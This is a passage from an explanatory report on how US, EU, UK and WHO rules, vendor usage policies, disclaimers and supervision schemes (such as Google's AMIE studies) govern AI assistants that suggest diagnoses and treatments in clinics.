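In principle, the FDA considers software that gives patients or their carers recommendations about a disease to be a device. But under other policies it leaves some low-risk software alone, and the January guidance does not settle how symptom checkers and health chatbots should be classified. Intended use complicates this further. According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots are not currently under FDA oversight, although a patient can ask one about a cough and get much the same answer as from a medical product.

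The guidance mentions AI only in a list of methods that software might use. It does not explain how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet criterion 4. It is also unclear how far the agency's lenient view of documentation software extends to scribes that begin to suggest diagnoses.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether patient-facing functions are riskier because patients are less able to judge an answer. The agency also asks about conversations that become more directive as they go on. A chatbot might begin by asking the woman in the example about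 her cough and end by telling her that she has bronchitis and can stay at home.

The FDA's discussion paper changes no policy. It also does not address which generative AI functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

### The antibiotic suggestion under the US criteria

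In the fever-and-cough case, the assistant reads typed notes and suggests an antibiotic to the doctor. It uses no image or signal, so it meets criterion 1. Symptoms, allergies and treatment guidelines are medical information, so it meets criterion 2.

Criterion 3 is less certain. The FDA says it would not enforce its rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic chosen from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But this applies only where one option is appropriate, and doctors can often choose among several antibiotics for pneumonia, even when the patient cannot take penicillin. A ranked list would be legally safer for the maker, because the FDA says that software offering guideline-based treatment options for adults with pneumonia symptoms can be exempt.

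To meet criterion 4, the assistant would have to show the doctor the guideline and the patient details behind its suggestion. This could prevent harm. If the screen shows "allergies: none recorded" next to "amoxicillin", a doctor who knows about the patient's hives and swollen face has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

Changing one feature at a time changes the result:

| Version of the assistant | Deciding criterion | Result |
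|---|---|---|
| Gives the doctor a ranked list and shows its basis | Meets all four | Not a device |
| Gives the doctor one antibiotic and shows its basis | 3: a single recommendation | The FDA does not enforce the device rules if only one option is appropriate |
| Also reads the chest X-ray | 1: it analyzes an image | Device |
| Reads the radiologist's report instead | Meets all four | Not a device |
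| Detects sepsis and tells the doctor to start treatment at once | 3 and 4: it directs an urgent decision | Device |
| Tells the patient which antibiotic she needs | 3: the user is not a professional | Device |

The criteria in the table classify software by its inputs, who uses it and whether that person can review it, not by its accuracy. An assistant that suggests amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy can therefore be exempt, while software that reads X-rays is a device however accurate it is.

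The last row is also relevant to Utah's pilots. A state can suspend its own licensing rules but cannot waive federal device law, so law professor Sara Gerke had good reason to ask whether Nolla's acne prescriber needed federal permission.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias.

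Article 26 covers organizations, such as clinics, that use a high-risk system. They must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the maker if they believe it presents a risk. A clinic that gave its doctors no time to check the system's antibiotic suggestions would find it hard to argue that it had supported them.

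Neither article requires a person to approve every output. The oversight has to suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so a human on the loop could be enough for some tasks. EU data protection law comes closer to a right to human review. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

The AI Act works alongside the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, which covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Europe has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a professional can review. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that prescribing software is a medical device if it checks a patient's data for contraindications, such as drug allergies. Drug-allergy alerts can be exempt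 in the US.

Industry groups wanted makers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Lawmakers rejected that, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, so both sets of rules will apply. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows the European Commission to limit duplicate duties where device law protects people equally well. It also softened the rule on staff training, so makers and users no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but must take measures to support that understanding.

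The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, including those on human oversight. For AI in medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For stand-alone systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes triage of emergency patients, they apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament. Until these duties apply, European clinics have to rely mainly on device law and their own rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, so the dates also apply to US makers that sell there.

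### The UK position and the WHO's guidance

In Great Britain, where the EU's AI Act does not apply, an assistant with a medical purpose comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Under these rules, makers have been able to certify much decision-support software themselves, as products in the lowest risk class. National Health Service (NHS) safety standards in England also require makers and the organizations using their software to assess its hazards. The NHS in England has separate guidance on AI scribes.

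An independent commission received 761 responses to an official consultation on the UK framework between December 2025 and February 2026, and 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People chose whether to respond, so the figure does not represent the public or the medical profession.

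The commission concluded in its September report that the rules suit products that don't change and need only one assessment, whereas AI products change quickly and perform differently from place to place. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists the commission's main proposals, including faster access to safe products, continuous monitoring and stronger powers to protect patients. The commission also found that public support for AI in healthcare depended partly on human oversight. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records. Accepting them does not change the law, so UK clinics do not yet have a new legal duty to review each output.

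In 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. The WHO warns about automation bias and recommends that a regulator assess and approve models for use in health care, as far as a country's resources permit. It also calls for independent audits after release when a model is in large-scale use. Its earlier guidance on AI, from 2021, says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. Neither document is binding on governments or clinics. The WHO wants independent assessment as well as human control, whereas the US exemption waives the FDA's assessment if a professional is able to review the output.

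### Whether the US exemption relies on an untested safeguard

This substitution makes sense if professionals catch most of the serious errors. Nine days after the FDA updated its guidance, University of Maryland researchers Goodman and Morgan (2026) gave reasons to doubt that anyone knows enough about whether professionals do, in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*. Goodman and Morgan describe human-in-the-loop decision support as software whose outputs a person checks "at least in theory".

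Much of their concern is about hand-offs, when an AI passes information to a doctor. They argue that making the output explainable does not settle how much to show, when or in what form. A doctor might do better with bullet points or a short summary, and with a long differential diagnosis or only the leading candidates. The doctor may miss a condition if the assistant shows too little, and may overlook an important detail or order needless tests if it shows too much.

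Goodman and Morgan are worried about autonomous agents with a human on the loop, because models are much worse at recognizing their limits than at passing medical exams. They compare the person monitoring such an agent to a school principal who learns about a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

Their article supports a broader objection to US law. The exemption depends on reviewers catching a reasonably high share of errors (c), yet makers don't have to measure that share to qualify. The trials in which doctors did better with AI than without it don't establish the value of c, because good suggestions could produce that benefit even if the doctors missed most of the bad ones.

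The January update is only a small part of the problem. Goodman and Morgan expect it to let clinics use many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA permission before. But Covington's narrower reading fits the text better, because the main change concerns single recommendations and Congress wrote the criterion on independent review in 2016. The objection therefore applies to the statute as much as to the new guidance.

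Opponents of stricter rules usually argue that they would keep useful tools from patients. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access and discourage investment. MedTech Europe, a trade association for device makers, has made a similar complaint about EU rules. It wanted to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties until August 2029, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. Both groups represent companies that would bear the cost of regulation, but the risk of delay is real. The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, and as of September 2026 none used generative AI. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so many companies stick to unregulated functions.

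If every antibiotic suggestion needed FDA authorization, some doctors would probably lose a helpful tool and turn to a general chatbot instead. But the same figures mean that no generative AI assistant in a US clinic had passed an FDA assessment by then, so patients were relying on whatever checks the makers, clinics and doctors chose to do.

The delay argument is much weaker against requiring makers to find out how well the review works than against requiring permission before sale. A maker could put known errors into test cases and count how many the clinicians catch, which need not delay a launch for long. Goodman and Morgan want funding for such research, larger trials with real patients, and data from companies, which can currently refuse to share it. They do not ask for the old guidance to be restored.

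The FDA may end up somewhere between these positions. In its discussion paper, the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care providers want makers to be responsible for safety and performance because makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Their argument is reasonable, regardless of who has to pay for an injury under malpractice law. A doctor who can judge one antibiotic suggestion still can't work out a model's error rate from the few patients seen in a morning.

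Before a clinic relies on its doctors' review, it can partly test how well they catch errors. It could mix a few suggestions to prescribe amoxicillin to invented patients with penicillin allergies into a set of correct suggestions, and count how many of the unsafe ones the doctors reject.

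## What warnings against use in real consultations do

Many of the models behind medical assistants come with a warning not to rely on them for patients, or not to use them in care at all. There are four kinds of warning. A research-only notice forbids clinical use of a released model or dataset. A statement of intended use describes what the maker designed a product to do. A usage policy is part of the contract with the customer. The large AI companies' policies require a licensed or qualified professional to take part when their models give individualized medical advice. A disclaimer is a sentence in the model's answer, such as "I am not a doctor".

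| Warning | Who should read it | How it should reduce harm | How it helps the maker legally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only notice | Anyone who downloads the model | It keeps an untested model away from patients. | The maker can argue that a clinic misused the model. |
| Statement of intended use | Developers and buyers | It tells developers what they must validate first. | It can keep the product outside medical device law. |
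| Usage policy | Companies and clinics that build on the model | It puts a professional between the model and the patient. | It makes the customer responsible by contract. |
| Disclaimer in an answer | The person who asked | It prompts them to check the answer or see a clinician. | The maker can show that it warned the user. |

### Research-only notices and statements of intended use

In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) described a chatbot trained on about 100,000 online conversations between patients and doctors. They released it for academic research and wrote that "any commercial use and clinical use is strictly prohibited". They gave three reasons: they had not built in enough safeguards and could not guarantee correct diagnoses or advice, the model had no licence for health care, and it was based on Meta's LLaMA, whose licence ruled out commercial use. The last reason would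 apply even to a model that never made a mistake, so a ban on clinical use does not by itself show how dangerous a model is.

The ban was justified in this case. Li and colleagues scored the chatbot by how closely its answers resembled those of doctors on a consultation website, which does not test safety. In one example, the chatbot suggested sinusitis to a patient with a one-sided headache and said there was no need to worry about a brain tumour. They counted this as a success because the online doctor had also suggested sinusitis. They also gave the chatbot a disease database that they called a gold standard, although its entry for a dislocated kneecap lists "problems during pregnancy" as a symptom.

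Anyone can still ignore the notice. The code, training data and model were free to download, and the researchers had no way to see who was using them.

Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* gives a more detailed warning. It describes MedGemma, a family of open medical models, as a starting point that developers must adapt and validate for their own purpose. The models' outputs "are not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis, patient management decisions, treatment recommendations" or other clinical practice. The most useful part of the card lists what Google had not tested. Google had not evaluated the model for conversations with several exchanges, so a developer building a history-taking chatbot would have to do that evaluation from the beginning. The safety tests used mainly English prompts. The model may also be more sensitive to the wording of a question than the general model it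 came from.

Google tells developers to validate MedGemma on data that reflect their own patients' age, sex and conditions, and their own equipment. It also advises them to use data that have never been public. Public test cases may have been in the model's training data, so a high score on them could partly reflect memorization.

The product page for the newer MedGemma 1.5 is easier to misread. Google DeepMind lists support for "preclinical interviews, triaging, and clinical decisions" among the possible uses and puts the warning against direct clinical use at the bottom. The list and the warning are compatible if a developer turns the model into a tested product with its own intended use. But a buyer who saw only the list could easily believe that Google had tested the model for triage.

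Google was stricter with an earlier set of medical models. Its *MedLM* guide, last updated in February 2024, ruled out use for "any diagnostic or therapeutic purpose", in direct patient care, or in any way that would need a device regulator's clearance. Two of the forbidden uses, a sepsis alarm and a tool that ranks depression treatments, closely match the FDA's examples of regulated software. Google probably wrote these terms with device law in mind as much as patient safety.

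These warnings are an imperfect guide to risk. Customers could still use MedLM to draft visit summaries and history notes if a person reviewed them. In the fever-and-cough case, a draft note with an incorrect entry of "no known drug allergies" could do as much harm as a bad diagnosis.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit building or offering tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also bar customers from suggesting that the AI holds professional credentials and from automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". A doctor who approves every antibiotic prescription surely meets the standard, but it is less clear whether a medical director who checks a monthly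 sample does. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to individual partners.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more precise, covering diagnosis, recommending or changing a treatment, and interpreting a person's symptoms for triage. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation before it reaches the patient, must have the authority to change it, and remains responsible for it. The customer must also tell the patient that AI helped to produce the advice. These requirements do not apply to general health information, explanations of a diagnosis that a professional has already given, internal drafts, or fixed rules that leave no judgement to the model. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes in this version, which took effect on 12 November, as clarifications.

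If a clinic used a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude for the woman with a fever and a cough, taking her history and summarizing it for the doctor would seem to count as internal drafting under this policy. But if the chatbot advised her to seek urgent care based on her answers, it would be interpreting symptoms to triage her, and a clinician would have to review that advice before she saw it. A clinician might not be available at ten in the evening, and the delay could be more dangerous than a needless trip to hospital. The clinic could instead program a fixed rule that sends a standard message about urgent care to any patient who reports breathlessness. The exemption for fixed rules appears to allow this, though the clinic should confirm that with Anthropic.

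A usage policy does not necessarily change how a chatbot answers. ChatGPT kept giving medical advice after OpenAI introduced an earlier version of its rule in October 2025, although many users concluded that it would stop, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explains. The law firm Baker Donelson's note to clients, *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, describes the revision as an attempt to limit liability for output that would stay the same. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presents a similar view of the terms used by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

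Another law firm's note, Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice* (2025), linked the change to growing concern that users mistake AI output for a diagnosis, and noted that seven lawsuits alleging wrongful death and other harms followed within days. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was preparing for them. Limiting liability is also compatible with protecting patients, and the current wording protects patients better than the old wording did. It is directed at people who build or offer tools for others, such as clinics or software vendors, rather than at patients asking about their own symptoms.

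Unlike the makers of a downloadable model, both companies can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, and Anthropic monitors use of its models for violations. But even a company that can see the model's answer usually can't tell whether a doctor read it before it reached the patient, so the clinic has to make sure of that itself.

### How often answers contain a disclaimer

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025. They collected 500 questions based on common internet searches, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they asked every model each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly stated a limit of its own, such as not being qualified to give medical advice.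 A suggestion to consult a doctor did not count.

The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, so it is weak evidence about language models in general at that time. The 2025 figure is an average of four models from different companies, each of which gave disclaimers in at most 2.1% of answers. Rates varied widely among the 2023 and 2024 models. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers.

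Even GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely gave disclaimers where a mistake could be most dangerous. It included one in 80.7% of answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of answers to questions about medication safety and drug interactions, such as whether amoxicillin is safe for a patient with a penicillin allergy.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,500 medical images and reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the rates they give for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which range from 26% to 69% depending on the type of image and would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%. Across the image tests, the more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. The researchers worry that users will overestimate a model that is usually right and never mentions its limits.

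*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) appears to show the opposite. In July 2025, four models answered 227 real patients' questions from the ChatDoctor collection. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised the patient to see a medical professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. Fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

The difference comes mostly from the definitions. Reis counted referrals, which Sharma and colleagues left out. Reis also recorded only the strongest warning in each answer, so that study can't show how many answers included a statement like "I am not a doctor". Both results can be true if the models of 2025 had largely stopped describing their own limits but still told people to see a doctor.

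Referrals are arguably more useful to a patient than disclaimers, if they reflect how urgent the problem is. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. All four models gave stronger advice for the more urgent questions. Only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions failed to tell the patient plainly to see a professional.

The models were less reliable about how soon patients should seek help. GPT-4o told patients to seek help urgently in only 23 of its 227 answers, and two of those were answers to low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency questions got no urgent advice. Some of those patients may have needed a prompt appointment rather than an ambulance. The ratings are also approximate, because GPT-4o itself did most of the scoring, with moderate to substantial agreement with doctors on a sample.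 Telling the woman with pneumonia to see her doctor would have added nothing, because she already had an appointment the next day and needed to know whether she could safely wait for it.

Three of the four models also told most low-urgency patients to see a professional, although the raters thought online advice would be enough at first. If nearly every answer ends with the same referral, patients can't use the referral to tell a minor illness from a serious one. Newer models have replaced all the models in both studies, so a clinic should count the disclaimers and referrals in its own product's answers.

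### Whether warnings change what people do

The experiments on disclaimers conflict. Reis cites a 2021 study of conversational assistants in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Reis also cites a 2025 study suggesting that disclaimers alone have little effect on how people see AI-written content or what they do with it. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the difference in the 2021 study may be small even though it was statistically significant. A spoken warning may be harder to skip than small print, which could explain part of the disagreement.

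Earlier research that Reis cites found that people tend to be more critical of medical advice labelled as AI-generated than of identical advice from a human expert. But the label may matter less than the advice itself. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, 1,502 US adults read fictional conversations in which someone asked for health advice. They trusted human nurses more than AI, but how intuitive the advice seemed mattered most. This is a problem when wrong advice sounds like common sense, such as when someone with a cough is wrongly told that they have bronchitis and should rest.

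Patients also have trouble recognizing bad advice. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* reports that participants trusted low-accuracy AI answers as much as doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them even when they were potentially harmful. Many patients therefore can't follow a disclaimer that tells them to check the answer. Referring them to someone who can check it would help more.

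These experiments tested the public, so they don't establish how a warning affects clinicians. A doctor can judge an antibiotic suggestion better than a patient can, but may see the same warning thirty times a day.

The main objection to disclaimers is that people stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer, but the maker can still point to it after an injury and blame the user for not checking. Doctors are in a weak position to object because, as Reis notes, they face malpractice risks if they rely on inaccurate AI content and remain liable for what happens to the patient. A vendor can add "review all output before use" at almost no cost, but the review takes the doctor several minutes per visit that the clinic may not have scheduled.

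Users arguably have some responsibility. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specializes in AI, told Bloomberg Government that people need to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". It is fair to expect this of someone using a general chatbot, but less fair of a patient whose clinic sent her a link to a chatbot.

The objection that a tired doctor may not notice a line of text at the end of the day applies mainly to disclaimers. A research-only notice can prevent a bad purchase if the buyer reads it just once, and a usage policy that requires a qualified reviewer can change who does what in the clinic.

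Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting it is a good idea, but people are likely to ignore disclaimers that appear in every answer. Reis suggests that the type of disclaimer may matter, since some are as general as "AI can make mistakes" and others fit the patient's situation. Neither study tested whether specific warnings work better than general ones. Until someone does, a clinic should not assume that an on-screen warning helps its doctors catch more errors, or give an assistant a riskier task because it displays one.

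### Laws that require clinics to tell patients about AI

Some laws require the clinic, rather than the AI's maker, to give the warning. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The law doesn't cover administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills.

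AB 3030 also exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. If the clinic's chatbot tells the woman what her chest X-ray means on its own, it must disclose that it is AI, but the clinic does not have to tell her that a model wrote the text if her doctor reviews it before sending it.

The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone review their messages, and it spares patients a notice about text that a doctor has adopted as their own. But it assumes the review was careful. A doctor who approves forty drafts in ten minutes may miss a wrong dose, and the patient would have no particular reason to question it. Patients catch errors in their own records, so telling them that AI was used could add a check. It could also make them doubt good advice, if they react to the label as people did in the research that Reis cites.

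Anthropic's policy has no such exemption. A California clinic that uses Claude to draft treatment advice must have a qualified person review the advice and must also tell the patient about the AI, even though the review alone would satisfy state law. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. In the EU, the AI Act requires makers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

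### Reading a product's warnings before clinical use

A clinic's AI assistant often combines one company's product with another company's model, and each may come with its own warnings. Someone at the clinic should read all of them before doctors use the assistant with patients.

1. Ask the vendor which model the product uses, including the version, and get the documents for both. The limits of MedGemma 1 may not apply to MedGemma 1.5, and the newer version may have others.
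2. Look for a ban on clinical use. If there is one, ask the vendor in writing why it does not apply. A new licence removes a legal obstacle, but only new testing removes a safety concern.
3. Compare the advertised uses with the intended use. If the brochure mentions triage and the statement of intended use does not, assume that nobody has tested the product for triage.
4. List the patients, languages and tasks that the maker has not tested. Then test those that the clinic needs, using its own cases, or exclude them.
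5. Turn every instruction to "verify" into a job for a named person, with a source to check against and time to do it. If nobody can do the check, do not use the assistant for that task.
6. Write down which duties the usage policies pass to the clinic, such as review by a qualified person or telling patients about AI. Repeat this when a policy changes, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's both did in November 2026.

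Step 5 is difficult when the warning is vague. Suppose an assistant that suggests antibiotics displays this line under every answer:

> AI can make mistakes. Always check important information.

The doctor learns nothing from this about which mistakes to expect or what to check. A better warning would name the task, the untested patients, the known failure and the required check. With invented test results, it might read:

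> This assistant suggests antibiotics for adults with a suspected chest infection. We have not tested it on pregnant patients or on patients who needed an interpreter. In 6 of 200 test cases, it suggested a penicillin for patients with a penicillin allergy because the allergy was recorded only in an old letter and not in the allergy list. Before you prescribe, ask the patient about drug allergies and what happened when they took the drug.

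The check does not rely on the allergy list because the list is incomplete in the known failure. The warning should appear on the screen where the doctor chooses the drug, and only when the assistant suggests a penicillin, so that doctors don't get used to it.

A maker can write a specific warning only if it has tested the product and counted the failures. If a vendor can offer only a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", the clinic should ask to see the test results. Once a maker knows about a failure, such as missing an allergy recorded in an old letter, it should try to fix it, for example by having the software search those letters before it suggests any drug.

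## Supervising an assistant that talks to the patient

A doctor can reject an assistant's bad antibiotic suggestion before the patient hears it. When a chatbot talks to the patient directly, no doctor checks its advice unless the clinic adds live supervision or delayed sign-off. Google has tested live supervision of its chatbot AMIE with real patients in Boston, and delayed sign-off with actors.

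| Step | Live supervision | Delayed sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | A doctor joins the patient on a video call and checks that the patient's screen is visible. | No clinician needs to be there. |
| During the chat | The doctor reads along and can stop it. | Software checks each reply and removes medical advice. |
| End of the chat | The chatbot may name possible diagnoses. The doctor corrects errors straight away. | The chatbot tells the patient that a doctor will review the case, then drafts a note and a message. |
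| Before advice reaches the patient | No separate approval | A doctor edits the drafts, then sends the message or arranges a consultation. |
| Doctor's time | The set-up, the whole chat and the debrief | The review, plus a consultation if the draft is not good enough |
| Main weakness | The patient may read a wrong reply before the doctor can react. | An emergency waits until someone opens the case. |

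Under live supervision, the supervisor does not approve each reply, so a chatbot that names diagnoses is still an autonomous agent, though closely watched. With delayed sign-off, the chatbot is a supervised tool as long as it gives no advice during the chat.

Live supervision also takes more of a doctor's time. If the set-up takes 5 minutes, the chat 20 and the debrief 5, a hundred chats would take 50 hours, in addition to the patients' appointments. That is reasonable for a trial or the first weeks of a new service, but hard to justify for routine use in a clinic that bought the chatbot because it was short of doctors.

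### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the problem, summarized the answers so the patient could correct them, and named possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. Research staff then emailed the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.

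The patients were adults already registered with the practice who spoke English as their primary language and had a single main complaint and a laptop or desktop computer. Triage staff had decided that none of them needed emergency care. The researchers excluded patients with a known pregnancy because of the hospital's research rules, and patients with mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for those complaints. The study therefore left out many patients for whom a wrong answer could be most dangerous.

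Two such patients started a chat anyway, one about a pregnancy-related concern and the other about mental health. The reason recorded for their appointments did not match what they wanted to talk about. Of the 114 patients who started, these two and 12 others did not finish, mostly because of technical problems. The other 100 completed the chat, and 98 of them attended their appointments.

The researchers began with a pilot of ten patients, then paused recruitment as planned and read all the transcripts and other data to check that the supervision was working. They made no changes to the protocol. A pilot of this size can reliably catch only frequent problems, since a failure that affects one chat in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten chats.

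Seven board-certified internal medicine doctors shared the supervision. The supervisor helped the patient to set up the video call, then turned off their own camera and microphone and watched the chat on the patient's shared screen. They had instructions to stop it in any of four situations:

1. They had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
2. The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the chat.
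3. They saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
4. The patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call to answer concerns and correct any errors. The supervisor was never the clinician who later saw the patient.

No supervisor stopped a chat for any of these reasons. The March 2026 preprint lists three times when a supervisor made a remark to the patient. In one case, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as if it were still to come.

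The study has since appeared in *The Lancet*, as Schaekermann (2026) announced on 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Four days later, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reported that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats, and mentioned one made-up statement. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, also described minor hallucinations and "frequent" additions, though six in about a hundred is not very frequent. Six corrections in 100 chats would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, and a clinic should plan for the higher number.

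In this study, the supervisors' corrections and additions were more useful than their power to stop a chat. Two of the three remarks in the preprint concerned possible emergencies, but neither situation met the criteria for stopping. A clinic that copied the stop criteria but left out the debrief would lose much of the benefit of having a doctor there.

### What zero stops in 100 chats can show

Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the 3/n rule for tests without a serious error. If the rate were 1%, a study of this size would have a 37% chance of recording no stops. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. Using AMIE before each one would have led to about 43 stops at a rate of 3%.

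The uncertainty is greater for each version of AMIE separately. After 50 chats, the researchers switched from the Gemini 2.5 Pro language model to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, and they may well be right. But with no stops in about 50 chats, either version's true stop rate could still be nearly 6%.

Supervisors can stop a chat only if they recognize the danger, and they may not notice when AMIE fails to ask a question it should have, so a low rate of stops doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of harm.

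Every patient in this single-arm study used AMIE, so it cannot show whether patients did better than they would have with a paper questionnaire or no preparation. It also cannot show that AMIE would be safe without supervision, because supervisors corrected errors before patients could act on them. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which the researchers think probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with claims they had found online. No patient went on to need emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE can send a patient with a real emergency to hospital.

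Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but still conclude that such chats before urgent care visits are "safe and feasible". The study provides good evidence that the chats are feasible, but its evidence of safety covers only selected patients with a doctor watching. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work and employs many of the researchers.

### AMIE's diagnoses and the unread transcripts

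Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or a very close one, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The match was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and came first for 55 (56%). Because AMIE could list up to seven diagnoses per patient, the 90% figure is better evidence that it considered the right condition than that a patient could rely on its first answer.

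For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a clinician who had often read AMIE's list first. If the list influenced the clinician, AMIE's score would be too high. The effect is probably not large, since AMIE also did well for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though slightly less well than for the others.

Doctors who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as the treating clinicians' plans, but they found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. By contrast, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the study of simulated visits published in *Nature*, found no domain in which doctors outperformed AMIE. The Boston clinicians could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only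 the chat. This makes the comparison unfair to AMIE as a test of reasoning, but the comparison reflects how a clinic would use AMIE.

The treating clinicians were a less reliable safeguard than the supervisors. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE had no connection to the clinic's record system, so staff had to secure the transcript and email it in time. Some clinicians also complained that it arrived outside their normal preparation time, which made them review the same patient more than once. In the other 44 surveys, clinicians called it helpful in 33 and somewhat harmful in one.

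The patients whose clinician had not read the transcript still had a normal appointment, so the clinician could ask everything again. Failing to read a transcript is more serious under delayed sign-off, because the review may be the only time a doctor considers the patient's problem.

### Delayed sign-off with guardrailed AMIE

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a version of AMIE that does not need a doctor present during the chat. This version, called guardrailed AMIE, divides the work among three agents, programs that use the same language model with different instructions.

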